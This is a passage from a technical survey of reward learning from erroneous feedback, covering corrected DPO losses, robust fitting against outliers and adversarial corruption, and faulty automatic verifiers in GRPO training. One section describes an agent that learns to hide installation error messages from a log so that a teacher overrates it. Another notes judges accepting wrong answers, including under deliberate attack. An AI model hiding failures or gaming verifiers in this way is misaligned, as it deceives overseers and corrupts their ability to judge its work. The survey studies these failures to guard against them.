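The order within each pair stays the same, but large gaps shrink more than small ones, which can change the best policy. Suppose the sweeping robot learns from comparisons of spotless floors with clean ones and clean floors with dirty ones. It learns a value of 1.83 for a clean floor and 1.83 + 0.78 = 2.61 for a spotless one. The ambitious route then appears to be worth 0.72 × 2.61 = 1.88, slightly more than the careful route, so the robot wrongly chooses the ambitious one.

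The learner needs to know ε to correct for the flips, but can't determine it from answers to a close comparison. If the teacher prefers A 80% of the time, the gap could be 1.39 with no flips or 1.95 with 10% flips. Obvious comparisons are more informative because almost every error on them is a flip. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that the learner knows ε, and suggest choosing it in practice by testing different values on held-out data.

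They apply the correction to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward function. With a penalty of weight β for departing from the original model, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(r*/β). The policy's probabilities therefore imply a reward gap between any two answers. For example, if training has doubled the probability of one answer and halved that of another, the implied gap is β log 4. DPO adjusts the policy until the implied gaps fit the teacher's comparisons.

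For a pair in which the teacher preferred w to l, DPO minimises the loss

L(w, l) = −log σ(implied gap between w and l)

Chowdhury and colleagues replace it with

[(1 − ε) L(w, l) − ε L(l, w)] / (1 − 2ε)

Like the corrected reward for random flips, this loss is correct on average. Averaged over flipped and unflipped answers, the terms for the reversed pair cancel, and the coefficients for the true pair add up to (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε. Dividing by the denominator, which is also 1 − 2ε, leaves the loss for the true pair.

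The correction increases the variance. With ε = 0.4, the loss becomes 3L(w, l) − 2L(l, w), so each flip has a much larger effect. For a policy with d parameters and n comparisons, Chowdhury and colleagues bound the loss in reward compared with the best policy by an amount of order

(1 / (1 − 2ε)) √(d/n)

The bound omits factors that depend on β and on how well the original model's answers cover the possible answers. It applies when ε is below 0.5 and a weighted sum of known features determines how likely the policy is to give each answer. Setting ε = 0 gives the bound for ordinary DPO with unflipped answers.

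As with flipped rewards, the learner needs 1/J² times as much data to reach the same accuracy. If 10,000 comparisons are enough without flips, it needs about 15,600 when 10% are flipped and 250,000 when 40% are flipped.

Chowdhury and colleagues trained the language model GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. Another model's score for the tone served as the true reward. They flipped 40% of the answers and used both DPO and the older method of fitting a reward function first. They compared the corrected loss with a "conservative" loss, which adds the two terms, (1 − ε) L(w, l) + ε L(l, w), instead of subtracting one from the other.

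| Training | Mean reward, DPO | Mean reward, fitted reward function |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% flips, ordinary loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40% flips, conservative loss | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% flips, corrected loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The conservative loss discourages confident predictions but does not remove the bias. It is based on label smoothing, which Lee and colleagues had also found ineffective against wrong answers.

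The film-review test favours the corrected loss because the errors were exactly the random flips that it assumes. Results on human comparisons are less clear. Chowdhury and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on people's judgements about helpful and harmless answers, assuming that 10% were flipped. The corrected loss improved the model's win rate by 51% against the answers people had preferred, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for the conservative loss.

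### A few arbitrary errors

Some errors don't occur at a fixed rate. An untrained person might approve of a household robot that works fast but damages furniture, or a malicious person might label harmful posts as acceptable. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, allow such errors to occur anywhere in the data, as long as they affect only a small part of it.

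Even a few flipped answers can distort the fitted reward. During fitting, each comparison's influence equals the probability that the current fit gives to the opposite answer. At a fitted reward gap of 5, a correct answer has an influence of 0.007 and a wrong one 0.993, so one error counts as much as 148 correct answers.

Their method, R³M, gives each comparison i its own error term δᵢ and assumes that the teacher gives the reported answer with probability σ(gᵢ + δᵢ). Here gᵢ is the fitted gap in favour of the reported winner. A large δᵢ explains an odd answer without changing the reward, but the learner pays a penalty of λ|δᵢ| for it. The best choice is

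δᵢ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − gᵢ, 0)

With λ = 0.5, the logarithm is 0, so δᵢ is 5 if the reported winner's fitted reward is 5 lower than the loser's, and 0 if the winner's is higher. δᵢ caps the influence of every comparison at λ, so the error in the example now counts as much as 75 correct answers instead of 148.

The cap also applies to ordinary Bradley–Terry errors, which the learner needs to estimate gaps. With λ = 0.5 and many comparisons of one pair, the fitted gap is about 1.5 when the true gap is 1 and there are no outliers. When the true gap is 5 and 10% of answers are flipped, the fitted gap is 2.8, which is closer to the truth than the 2.1 from ordinary fitting but still far too low.

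Bukharin and colleagues' theorem covers single choices with a limited number of states and actions. Suppose s of n comparisons are outliers, and both the rewards and the error terms are bounded. The average squared error in the fitted gaps is then at most

(4/γ²) (4s/n + C₀SA/n)

where C₀ is a constant and SA is the number of combinations of state and action. Without outliers, the bound is of order SA/n. The outliers therefore don't change the order as long as there are no more of them than combinations.

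For the error to go to zero, the number of outliers must grow more slowly than the data, for example from 100 in the first 10,000 comparisons to 1,000 in the first million. If the share of outliers stays at 5%, the first term never shrinks. The factor 4/γ² grows exponentially with the limits on rewards and errors and can easily reach tens of thousands, so the theorem is better for describing how the error scales than for predicting its size.

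However, the theorem doesn't show that the error terms help. It uses a penalty equivalent to λ = 1 in the formula above, which makes every δᵢ 0 and reduces the method to ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting. The evidence for R³M therefore comes from its experiments.

In one set of tests, Bukharin and colleagues trained three simulated robots with the answers to the clearest comparisons reversed. The table shows each robot's return with ordinary fitting and then with R³M, as a share of its return when it learned from the true reward.

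| Answers reversed | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.88 / 0.92 | 0.19 / 0.29 |
| 12.5% | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.75 / 0.82 | 0.15 / 0.19 |
| 25% | 0.09 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.26 | 0.08 / 0.16 |

Reversing a quarter of the answers ruined training with either method. In Chowdhury and colleagues' test, ordinary DPO still reached a mean reward of 0.88 with 40% of answers flipped at random. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but errors on the clearest pairs influence the fit most, so they should do more harm than the same number of random errors.

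R³M also helped with a very short-sighted teacher, who gave each step 0.3 times the weight of the next. The score on HalfCheetah rose from 0.69 to 0.79. A short-sighted teacher's errors are systematic and may not be rare. The results may overstate how well both methods work, because Bukharin and colleagues chose the settings with the highest true return, which a designer without a reward function couldn't measure.

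They then applied R³M to two datasets of real human comparisons without adding errors. It flagged 1.2% of comparisons in a dialogue dataset and 10.8% in a summarisation dataset by giving them positive error terms. These figures don't measure the share of wrong answers, because they depend on λ and R³M can also flag honest answers when the two options were close in quality. But the choices of the language model Claude 3 matched the human answers less often on the flagged comparisons than on the rest.

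Adding R³M to DPO raised the win rate against the original model from 60% to 64% in dialogue and from 58% to 62% in summarisation, as judged by Claude 3. With 800 test prompts per task, chance could account for part of these gains. In summarisation, removing suspicious comparisons and training again did about as well but took twice the computation.

### Adversarial errors in a fixed dataset

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) models an attacker who can inspect a finished dataset and rewrite any fraction ε of it, including the recorded behaviour as well as the answers. The teacher otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry model.

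The learner first filters out records with unusual behaviour, then repeatedly fits a reward to the comparisons that best match its current reward estimate. With 1,000 comparisons and ε = 0.05, it uses the 950 best matches in each round and stops when the fit no longer improves. It then passes the final estimate to an algorithm for learning from corrupted numerical rewards, such as the one by Zhang and colleagues.

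This works well if the data cover every kind of behaviour. If they cover only what a good policy would do, many rewards may fit the comparisons about equally well. The learner then picks a policy that does well even under the least favourable of these rewards.

The bounds apply to linear MDPs with d features and H steps. They assume that ε is known and that the learner has enough data that only the corruption limits its performance. The table leaves out constants, logarithms, and factors that measure coverage.

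| What the data cover | Loss compared with the best policy | Power of ε at ε = 1% | At ε = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every direction in feature space | (H³ + √(Hd)) ε, approximately | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| What the best policy does | H²d √ε + H^(5/4) d^(3/4) ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| The same, with a stricter condition on the best policy's average features | H²d^(3/2) √ε | 0.1 | 0.01 |

(For the second row, the last two columns give ε^(1/4), the larger power.)

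As with numerical rewards, more data doesn't lower the bound if ε stays fixed. Reducing ε does lower it, but more slowly when coverage is weaker. Halving the bound requires halving ε in the first case but dividing it by about 16 in the second. With numerical rewards, coverage of the best policy is enough for a bound that grows with √ε. Mandal and colleagues need the stricter condition to match that bound with comparisons.

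The other factors are large too. In ten-step episodes, H³ is 1,000, so at ε = 1% even the first bound allows a loss of 10, which is the most any policy could lose if each step earns at most 1.

### Adversarial errors during learning

A learner that collects its own comparisons can test behaviour that the data don't yet cover. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026), the teacher compares what the learner did after each episode with one fixed reference run. An adversary sees the honest answer before deciding whether to flip it, and can flip up to C answers over K episodes.

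The learner in this model tries to avoid bad outcomes. It maximises the average reward in the worst fraction α of episodes, a measure known as conditional value at risk. With α = 1 this is the ordinary average, and with α = 0.2 it is the average over the worst fifth. If the learner knows the transition probabilities, its regret is at most of order

(d/κ) √(K/α) + dC/(κα)

Here κ is the smallest slope of the curve that maps reward gaps to answer probabilities. For the Bradley–Terry curve, the slope falls from 0.25 at a gap of 0 to 0.007 at a gap of 5, so near-certain answers weaken the bound considerably.

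With no flips, only the first term and some smaller ones remain. The flips dominate when C exceeds √(αK). For a million episodes, this threshold is 1,000 flips when α = 1 and about 450 when α = 0.2. Flips matter more when α is small because they can change which episodes the learner counts among the worst, as well as how it values them.

The theorem assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that the total reward for an episode is bounded. The learner must also know the curve and an upper limit on C, and it must solve the planning problem exactly. If it has to learn the transitions of an MDP with S states and A actions, the bound gains a term of order (H/α)(SA + S√(AK)). The adversary can't alter the transitions.

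The algorithm limits the damage by giving less weight to comparisons that involve unfamiliar behaviour, much as Ye and colleagues' method does with isolated records. It sets each weight before the teacher answers, so the adversary can't affect it. It also widens its margin of error to allow for C flips.

Ni and Lai tested the algorithm in a two-step problem with nine options, 6,000 episodes and α = 0.2. They allowed 20 flips, or 0.3% of all answers, and tried four ways of placing them. With known transitions, the algorithm's average regret was between 2,603 and 2,700, compared with 5,367 to 5,505 for a version that weighted every comparison equally. When both had to learn the transitions, the algorithm's average regret was between 3,559 and 3,630, compared with 5,943 to 6,026 for the equal-weight version.

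A third learner assumed that nobody had flipped any answers. It sometimes had lower regret than the robust versions because it used narrower margins and spent less time exploring. But those margins became unreliable as flips increased. With known transitions, they included the true reward throughout training in 80% of runs with 60 flips, but in no runs with 80 flips (1.3% of answers).

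## Teachers misled by what they see or believe (from 2024)

Another group of models derives a teacher's errors from what the teacher sees and believes, whereas the models of flipped answers specify only how often the teacher errs. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which people judged videos of a simulated robot hand learning to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but people approved because they thought it was holding the ball.

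### Judging from a log file

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a teacher who sees only part of what happened. From an observation o, such as a log file, the teacher forms a belief B(s | o), the probability that the course of events was s. They then compare attempts as in the Bradley–Terry model, but use the return they expect under this belief instead of the true return G(s):

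apparent return(o) = Σₛ B(s | o) G(s)

A learner that takes the answers at face value infers the apparent return. With unlimited comparisons, it learns the policy with the highest apparent return, provided that the same events always produce the same observation. Direct preference optimisation has the same problem.

In the paper's main example, an agent has earned a reward of 1 by installing the drivers for a graphics card. It can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on the card. Success adds 10 to the reward, and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also discard any error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. A hidden failure subtracts 6 instead, because the teacher dislikes concealment.

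If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the agent either stopped after installing the drivers (a return of 1) or hid a failure (1 − 6 = −5). A teacher who finds these equally likely estimates the return at −2. A failure visible in the log has a return of −4, so hiding it raises the teacher's estimate by 2 but lowers the actual return by 1.

The table compares two cases. In the first, which involves this teacher, installation succeeds half the time. In the second, installation succeeds 10% of the time, and the teacher is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure.

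| Agent's choice | True return, 50% success | Apparent return, trusting teacher | True return, 10% success | Apparent return, suspicious teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the agent should show errors but learns to hide them. It would learn the right policy only if the teacher's suspicion were above 5/6, or about 83%.

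In the second case, the agent should stop, but the suspicious teacher mistakes stopping for a hidden failure. The agent therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, without hiding the errors. No level of suspicion fixes this, because hiding errors always looks better than stopping: it leaves either the same log as stopping or a visible success.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

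Lang and colleagues define these two failures using the average overestimation E⁺ and the average underestimation E⁻. E⁺ is the average amount by which an attempt's apparent return exceeds its true return, and E⁻ is the average amount by which it falls short. Each average includes all attempts, counting those without that error as 0.

- A policy shows deceptive inflation, compared with a reference policy, if its E⁺ and its apparent return are both higher.
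- It shows overjustification if its E⁻ and its true return are both lower.

In the first case above, hiding errors raises E⁺ from 0 to 1.5. In the second case, showing errors lowers E⁻ from 5.4 to 0, but the true return falls from 1 to −2.5. Neither definition requires the agent to have any intent.

Suppose training settles on a policy that looks better than the truly best policy but is worse. Lang and colleagues proved that it must then show at least one of the two failures. The reason is that, for any policy,

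apparent return = true return + E⁺ − E⁻

If the apparent return is higher and the true return is lower, E⁺ − E⁻ must have risen. Either E⁺ rose, which is deceptive inflation, or E⁻ fell, which is overjustification.

The problem would disappear if the teacher knew exactly which policy had produced the log and reasoned perfectly about it. A teacher who knew that the agent always tried to install CUDA and hid its errors would recognise a silent log as a failure. But the teacher usually doesn't know the policy.

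### What known beliefs reveal

A learner that knows the teacher's beliefs can sometimes infer the true returns. In another of the paper's examples, an agent installs Python and can then try to install NumPy, a numerical library. The log records failed NumPy installations but not successful ones.

Suppose doing nothing is worth 0, Python is worth 1, a failed attempt at NumPy is worth −1 and a success is worth 5. The learner finds the value of a failure by comparing a failed attempt without Python with doing nothing. It can then work out the value of Python from a log with Python and a failure. Only a log that shows Python and nothing else is ambiguous. If the teacher thinks there's a 10% chance that a success is hidden, they value this log at 1.5. The learner can solve 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × x = 1.5 to find that Python and NumPy together are worth 6.

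In the CUDA example, however, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Suppose the teacher considers both equally likely. Success is truly worth 10 either way, but rewards of 5 with errors shown and 15 with errors suppressed have the same average, so they would produce exactly the same answers from the teacher. Even with unlimited data and a perfect model of the teacher's beliefs, a learner could infer the rewards of 5 and 15, which would lead it to suppress errors.

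In general, a change to the return function goes undetected if it averages to zero under the teacher's belief for every observation. The changed returns must also come from some reward function that gives each state a fixed reward. Lang and colleagues write the set of such changes as

ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**

where **B** averages returns under the teacher's beliefs and **Γ** adds up state rewards into returns. Comparisons determine the true returns, up to a constant, exactly when this set contains only zero. When it contains more, some of the returns that fit the answers can lead to a worse policy than ignoring the problem would.

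Lang and colleagues tested the correction with a simulated teacher in four versions of the two examples. Ordinary training failed in all four. When given a correct model of the teacher's beliefs, the learner found the best policy in three, although in one of those it succeeded by luck because the teacher's answers still left the rewards ambiguous.

A real teacher's beliefs are never known exactly. If there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes an error in the inferred returns that is at most proportional to it. The constant of proportionality depends on the task and the beliefs, and it can be large when different returns produce nearly the same answers.

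### Beliefs about features

A harder problem is that nobody forms a probability for every possible course of events. Lang and Forré assume instead that people think in features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. The teacher's rating of an observation is the sum of the features they believe are present, each weighted by how much they like it:

rating(o) = Σ (believed strength of the feature in o) × (weight of the feature)

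The learner must know the list of features, how strongly each is present in any actual behaviour, and how strongly the teacher believes each is present in any observation, so only the weights are unknown.

Suppose the teacher rates one video 9, believing that the grasp is 0.9 complete and that the table is undamaged. They rate another video 1, believing that the grasp is 0.5 complete and that the hand scratched the table. The learner can deduce weights of 10 for a grasp and −4 for a scratch. This deduction holds even if the hand in the first video was only in front of the ball, because the learner attributes the 9 to what the teacher thought they saw. The learner can then pursue real grasps.

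If the teacher always believed in a scratch exactly as strongly as in a grasp, the learner could work out only the sum of the two weights, which is 6. This ambiguity would be harmless if grasps and scratches always went together in reality too. Lang and Forré call a model complete if the teacher's beliefs vary enough to span every combination of features that can occur, and they proved that the ambiguity disappears in such a model.

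The learner can do without the teacher's own list of features by using a different model that "covers" the true one. A covering model can represent every set of returns and ratings that the true model allows. If it is also complete, the learner can use it to infer the correct returns.

For example, the learner might distinguish left-hand grasps from right-hand grasps, while the teacher thinks only of grasps. The learner's finer model covers the teacher's if the strengths of the left-hand and right-hand features always add up to the strength of the teacher's grasp feature, both in what happened and in what the teacher believes. But if all the videos show the left hand, the learner can't determine the weight for right-hand grasps. A longer list of features is more likely to cover the teacher's, but it needs more varied observations to be complete.

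Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model. Researchers can already extract many human-understandable features from these representations with linear methods. The proposal is preliminary, and the covering theorem doesn't show that any existing model meets its conditions.

### Means mistaken for ends

A teacher who sees everything correctly can still mislead a learner by rating a step for what they expect it to lead to. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them and eat them to stay healthy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how much harm can follow from confusing these two reasons.

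Their example has three states, which could describe a robot that uses a shared ladder. While the robot waits, it earns 0, and the ladder has a 1% chance of becoming free at each step. On the ladder, the robot loses 1 per step. From there it can move on to a prize worth 100, and then it returns to waiting. If it always moves on, it earns an average of 0.97 per step. The worst it can do is stay on the ladder forever, which earns −1 per step.

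The ladder is valuable as a means, because the prize is one step away. Under the best policy, being on the ladder is worth 97 more than waiting. A reward function conflates means and ends to degree β if, apart from its scale and a constant, it equals

(1 − β) × true reward + β × value

At β = 3%, the ladder's reward changes from −1 to 0.97 × (−1) + 0.03 × 97 = 1.94, if waiting still counts as 0.

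| Policy | True reward per step | Learned reward per step, β = 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Keep waiting | 0 | 0 |
| Collect the prize whenever possible | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Stay on the ladder | −1 | 1.94 |

The learner therefore chooses the worst possible policy, and with these numbers it does so whenever β is above about 2%. Marklund and colleagues proved that any fixed degree of conflation, however small, has this effect if the prize is large enough and the probability that the ladder is free is low enough.

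Ordinary learning from comparisons can produce far more conflation than this. Suppose the teacher judges a stretch of behaviour by its rewards plus the value of its final state, while the learner assumes the teacher considers only the rewards. If the comparisons are between single steps from the same state, and together they link all the states, the learned reward converges to the value function. This is complete conflation (β = 1), and the robot stays on the ladder if the prize is worth more than about 1.01. Longer stretches give a mixture of reward and value, which can still be harmful.

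Treating the advantage of an action as its reward would avoid this problem in principle. Staying on the ladder has an advantage of −1.97, while moving on has an advantage of 0. Marklund and colleagues cite a proof by Knox and colleagues that exact advantages preserve the best policies, but Knox and colleagues also found that learners did poorly with approximate advantages.

Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In Ho and colleagues' study, people's praise gave the virtual dogs a similar incentive to keep circling.

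Marklund and colleagues expect the problem wherever the learner can reach highly rewarded states only rarely but can stay in a state that leads to them. But their theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example, and they doubt that real learned rewards are exact mixtures of reward and value.

### What the teacher thinks the learner can do

The value of a step also depends on how well the agent will act afterwards. A road along a cliff may be the best route for a skilled driver and the worst for a clumsy one. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether people take the agent's skill into account when they compare behaviour.

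They recruited 259 people online to compare videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car obey the traffic laws and overtake safely. A second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing a faster and a more cautious drive along the same route. All the driving in these clips was legal.

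After attention checks and other exclusions, 146 people remained. The researchers randomly dropped eight to leave 46 in each group. For each person, they averaged only the answers that person had marked as extremely confident.

People who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more strongly than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.31, which Dandekar and colleagues call small. If one person is picked at random from each group, the one who saw the crashes is 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no introductory video (p = 0.23 and 0.85).

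The study supports the claim that people's beliefs about the car changed their answers, but the researchers excluded 44% of participants and many of the remaining answers, so the size of the effect is uncertain. They didn't train a car on the answers.

They argue that the teacher should judge actions by what the learner will be able to do after training. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a risky one leads to a choice between winning 10 and losing 10. A teacher who assumes perfect play prefers the risky action. If the trained learner will choose correctly only 40% of the time, the risky action is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2 on average.

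Dandekar and colleagues tested this in a small grid with a goal and two cliffs. The learner sometimes acted at random, and a simulated teacher assumed a certain rate of random actions.

| Learner's random actions | Return if the teacher assumes none | Return if the teacher assumes the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| 10% | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 30% | −4.1 | −3.7 |
| 50% | −8.5 | −7.4 |

An accurate belief helped when the learner was very unreliable, but at 10% it did worse than assuming the learner was perfect. Accurate beliefs therefore had no large or consistent advantage in this test.

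### When the model of the teacher is wrong

All these corrections require a model of the teacher, and no model of a person is exact. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how much a small error in the model can distort the inferred reward. In their setup, the teacher demonstrates the task, and the learner picks the reward that makes the demonstrations most likely under its model of the teacher.

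They first show that when actions are continuous, such as steering angles, a person's behavior can be arbitrarily close to the learner's model of it in every state, and the learner can still infer a badly wrong reward. The squared error in the reward's parameters can be more than half the largest possible error, even if every demonstrated action is the one the person was most likely to take.

The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the demonstrations. Suppose that, under one reward, the person is 1,000 times as likely as the model predicts to steer within a tiny range around 12.3 degrees. If that range contains only 0.1% of the person's choices, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, is only about 0.006. But each demonstration in the range is 1,000 times stronger evidence for that reward than the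 learner's model implies, and for ten such demonstrations together the factor is 10³⁰.

Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, and their second result excludes them. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, both for the person and for the model. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, increasing the reward for chocolate must never make them switch to vanilla. The average squared error in the parameters is then at most

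(2/c) × average KL divergence between the person and the model

where c measures how strongly concave the function is. With c = 0.5 and a divergence of 0.01, the bound is 0.04, which corresponds to an error of about 0.2. Halving the divergence halves the bound. The average covers only the states the person visits, so errors elsewhere in the model don't count.

The condition can fail even in a simple navigation problem. But in simulated grids and a moon-landing game, Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward, including when they used demonstrations from real people.

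A small error in the reward can still lead to a bad policy. Hong and colleagues point out that some environments amplify small errors, so they measure the error in the reward rather than in the learner's performance. In the ladder environment, for example, a 3% conflation produces the worst policy.

Larger modelling errors are common, because the standard model assumes people are noisy but otherwise rational. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares learners that use an accurate model of a simulated person's irrationality with learners that always use the standard model. Using the wrong model made reward inference much worse than the irrationality itself did, and the irrationality sometimes made the reward easier to infer. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to consider a larger one. A learner that assumes they considered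 both will infer that the nearby reward is almost as good.

Some mistakes about the teacher leave the ranking of policies unchanged. For example, a learner that misjudges how consistently a Bradley–Terry teacher picks the better option might infer gaps between options that are all twice their true size. This error matters only if something else in the training has a fixed scale, such as a penalty for departing from the original model, because the learner will then depart too far. By contrast, mistaking value for reward or an apparent return for a true one can change the ranking.

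Lang and colleagues cite Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) to show that a wrong model of how people choose can lead to wrong rewards. They also cite a result by Mindermann and Armstrong that a learner can't avoid this problem by inferring the model and the reward together without further assumptions. Someone who likes vegetables and chooses what they like behaves exactly like someone who hates vegetables and always chooses what they hate. As in the No Free Lunch theorem, the learner can't tell the two apart by making more observations of the same kind.

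## Automatic verifiers that accept wrong answers or reject right ones (2025 and 2026)

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), developers train a language model on the verdicts of an automatic teacher, called a verifier. The verifier can be a program that checks a final answer, a set of tests for computer code, or another language model, and it gives each finished answer a 1 or a 0. Even a program that compares answers with an answer key makes mistakes, though it has no beliefs to model. According to Gupta and Joshi, the language model DeepSeek-R1 popularised RLVR, which most open reasoning models now use.

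### How GRPO learns from verdicts

DeepSeek-R1 used an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and the verifier passes or fails each one. GRPO then turns each reward rᵢ into an advantage by comparing it with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight answers pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each failing answer has an advantage of −0.58. GRPO makes each answer more or less likely in proportion to its advantage. If all eight answers get the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

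The verdicts are the only information about quality, so a wrong answer that passes gets exactly as much reinforcement as a right one.

### How often verifiers are wrong

Gupta and Joshi collected error rates from many studies. Programs that check a final answer against a key mostly err by rejecting right answers. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are right, but on average they reject 7% to 14% of right answers. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of right answers. These rejections are usually caused by differences in formatting, notation or language. Four configurations of widely used maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the key.

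In a sample of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were right. This is a share of the rejections, so it can be much higher than the false negative rate, the share of right answers that are rejected. For example, if 86% of a model's answers are right and a checker rejects 10% of those along with all the wrong ones, about 38% of the rejected answers are right.

Unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs, more often produce false positives, because a wrong program passes if no test exposes its mistake. The original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, passed 15.3% of the programs that failed a much larger set of tests. Only about half of those programs were wrong on inspection, since the larger set also contains mistakes. Tests can also reject correct programs. When language models wrote tests to repair weak test suites, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference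 solution.

Language models used as judges tend to approve too many answers, though not always. The table gives three measurements from the survey, with J calculated from the two rates. MATH-500 is a set of 500 maths problems. Some of the wrong answers used to test the third verifier were artificial.

| Verifier | False positives | False negatives | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker on MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
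| Language model on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for maths | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

Deliberate attacks can push the false positive rates of model judges far above these levels, and larger judges are not reliably safer.

Some apparent errors come from a difference in standards. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, ran an existing maths checker on 60 answers that a stricter standard counted as wrong. The checker accepted 10 of them, all of which mentioned the right value but did not present it as a final answer.

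Researchers measured almost all of these rates on fixed sets of answers, and the rates can change as a model improves. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. It also rejected 49% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% of right answers to the easiest quarter.

### Why the sign of J sets the direction

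*Rate or Fate?* derives how such errors affect GRPO when they are random. Let p be the probability that the model answers a given problem wrongly. Right answers pass with probability 1 − ρ₋ and wrong ones with probability ρ₊, so the average reward is

q = (1 − p)(1 − ρ₋) + pρ₊ = 1 − ρ₋ − Jp

Each reward is 0 or 1, so its standard deviation σ is √(q(1 − q)). In a large group, the average advantages are then

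- for a right answer, (1 − ρ₋ − q)/σ = Jp/σ
- for a wrong answer, (ρ₊ − q)/σ = −J(1 − p)/σ

The gap between them is J/σ. For a verifier with ρ₊ = 0.1 and ρ₋ = 0.3 and a model that is wrong half the time, q is 0.4, σ is 0.49 and the gap is 1.2. A perfect verifier would give a gap of 2.

With a small learning rate η, the probability of a wrong answer changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

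One factor of p(1 − p) appears because GRPO learns by comparing right answers with wrong ones, so it needs both. The other appears because a probability near 0 or 1 hardly moves when the model's internal scores change.

Everything on the right side of the equation except J is positive, so the outcome depends on the sign of J. Wrong answers die out if J is positive and come to dominate if it is negative, while at zero the model drifts in no particular direction. Rad and colleagues conclude that, as long as J is positive, noise changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up.

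The rate doesn't depend on J alone, however. Solving the equation for a model that starts with 50% wrong answers gives these training times, in units of 1/η:

| Verifier | J | Until 10% are wrong | Until 1% | Until 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 5 | 20 | 200 |
| 40% false positives only | 0.6 | 7 | 26 | 260 |
| 40% false negatives only | 0.6 | 11 | 89 | 8,200 |

Late in training, nearly all answers are right. A verifier without false negatives then accepts nearly everything, so the few answers it rejects get a large negative advantage. With 40% false negatives, most of the answers it rejects are right, and the wrong ones get a much smaller negative advantage. The share of wrong answers eventually falls as 1/t² in the first two rows but only as 1/t in the third.

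The result also assumes that groups are large, learning steps are small, and every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. The model must sometimes answer correctly, because GRPO can't reinforce an answer that never appears.

Finally, there must be no penalty for departing from the original model. With a penalty, noise does change the outcome, because training settles where the penalty balances the reward, and noise weakens the reward's effect. Suppose half of the original model's answers are wrong and the penalty is small enough that training with a perfect verifier reduces this to 3%. In the simplest version of the equation, a verifier with ρ₊ = 0.1 and ρ₋ = 0.3 would leave about 10% of answers wrong, however long training continued.

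### A test on code generation

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems, with no penalty for departing from the original model. They treated the unit tests as correct and randomly flipped some of their verdicts. The table shows the share of 594 other problems that the model solved on the first attempt after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs. Before training, it solved about 12.8%.

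| J | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

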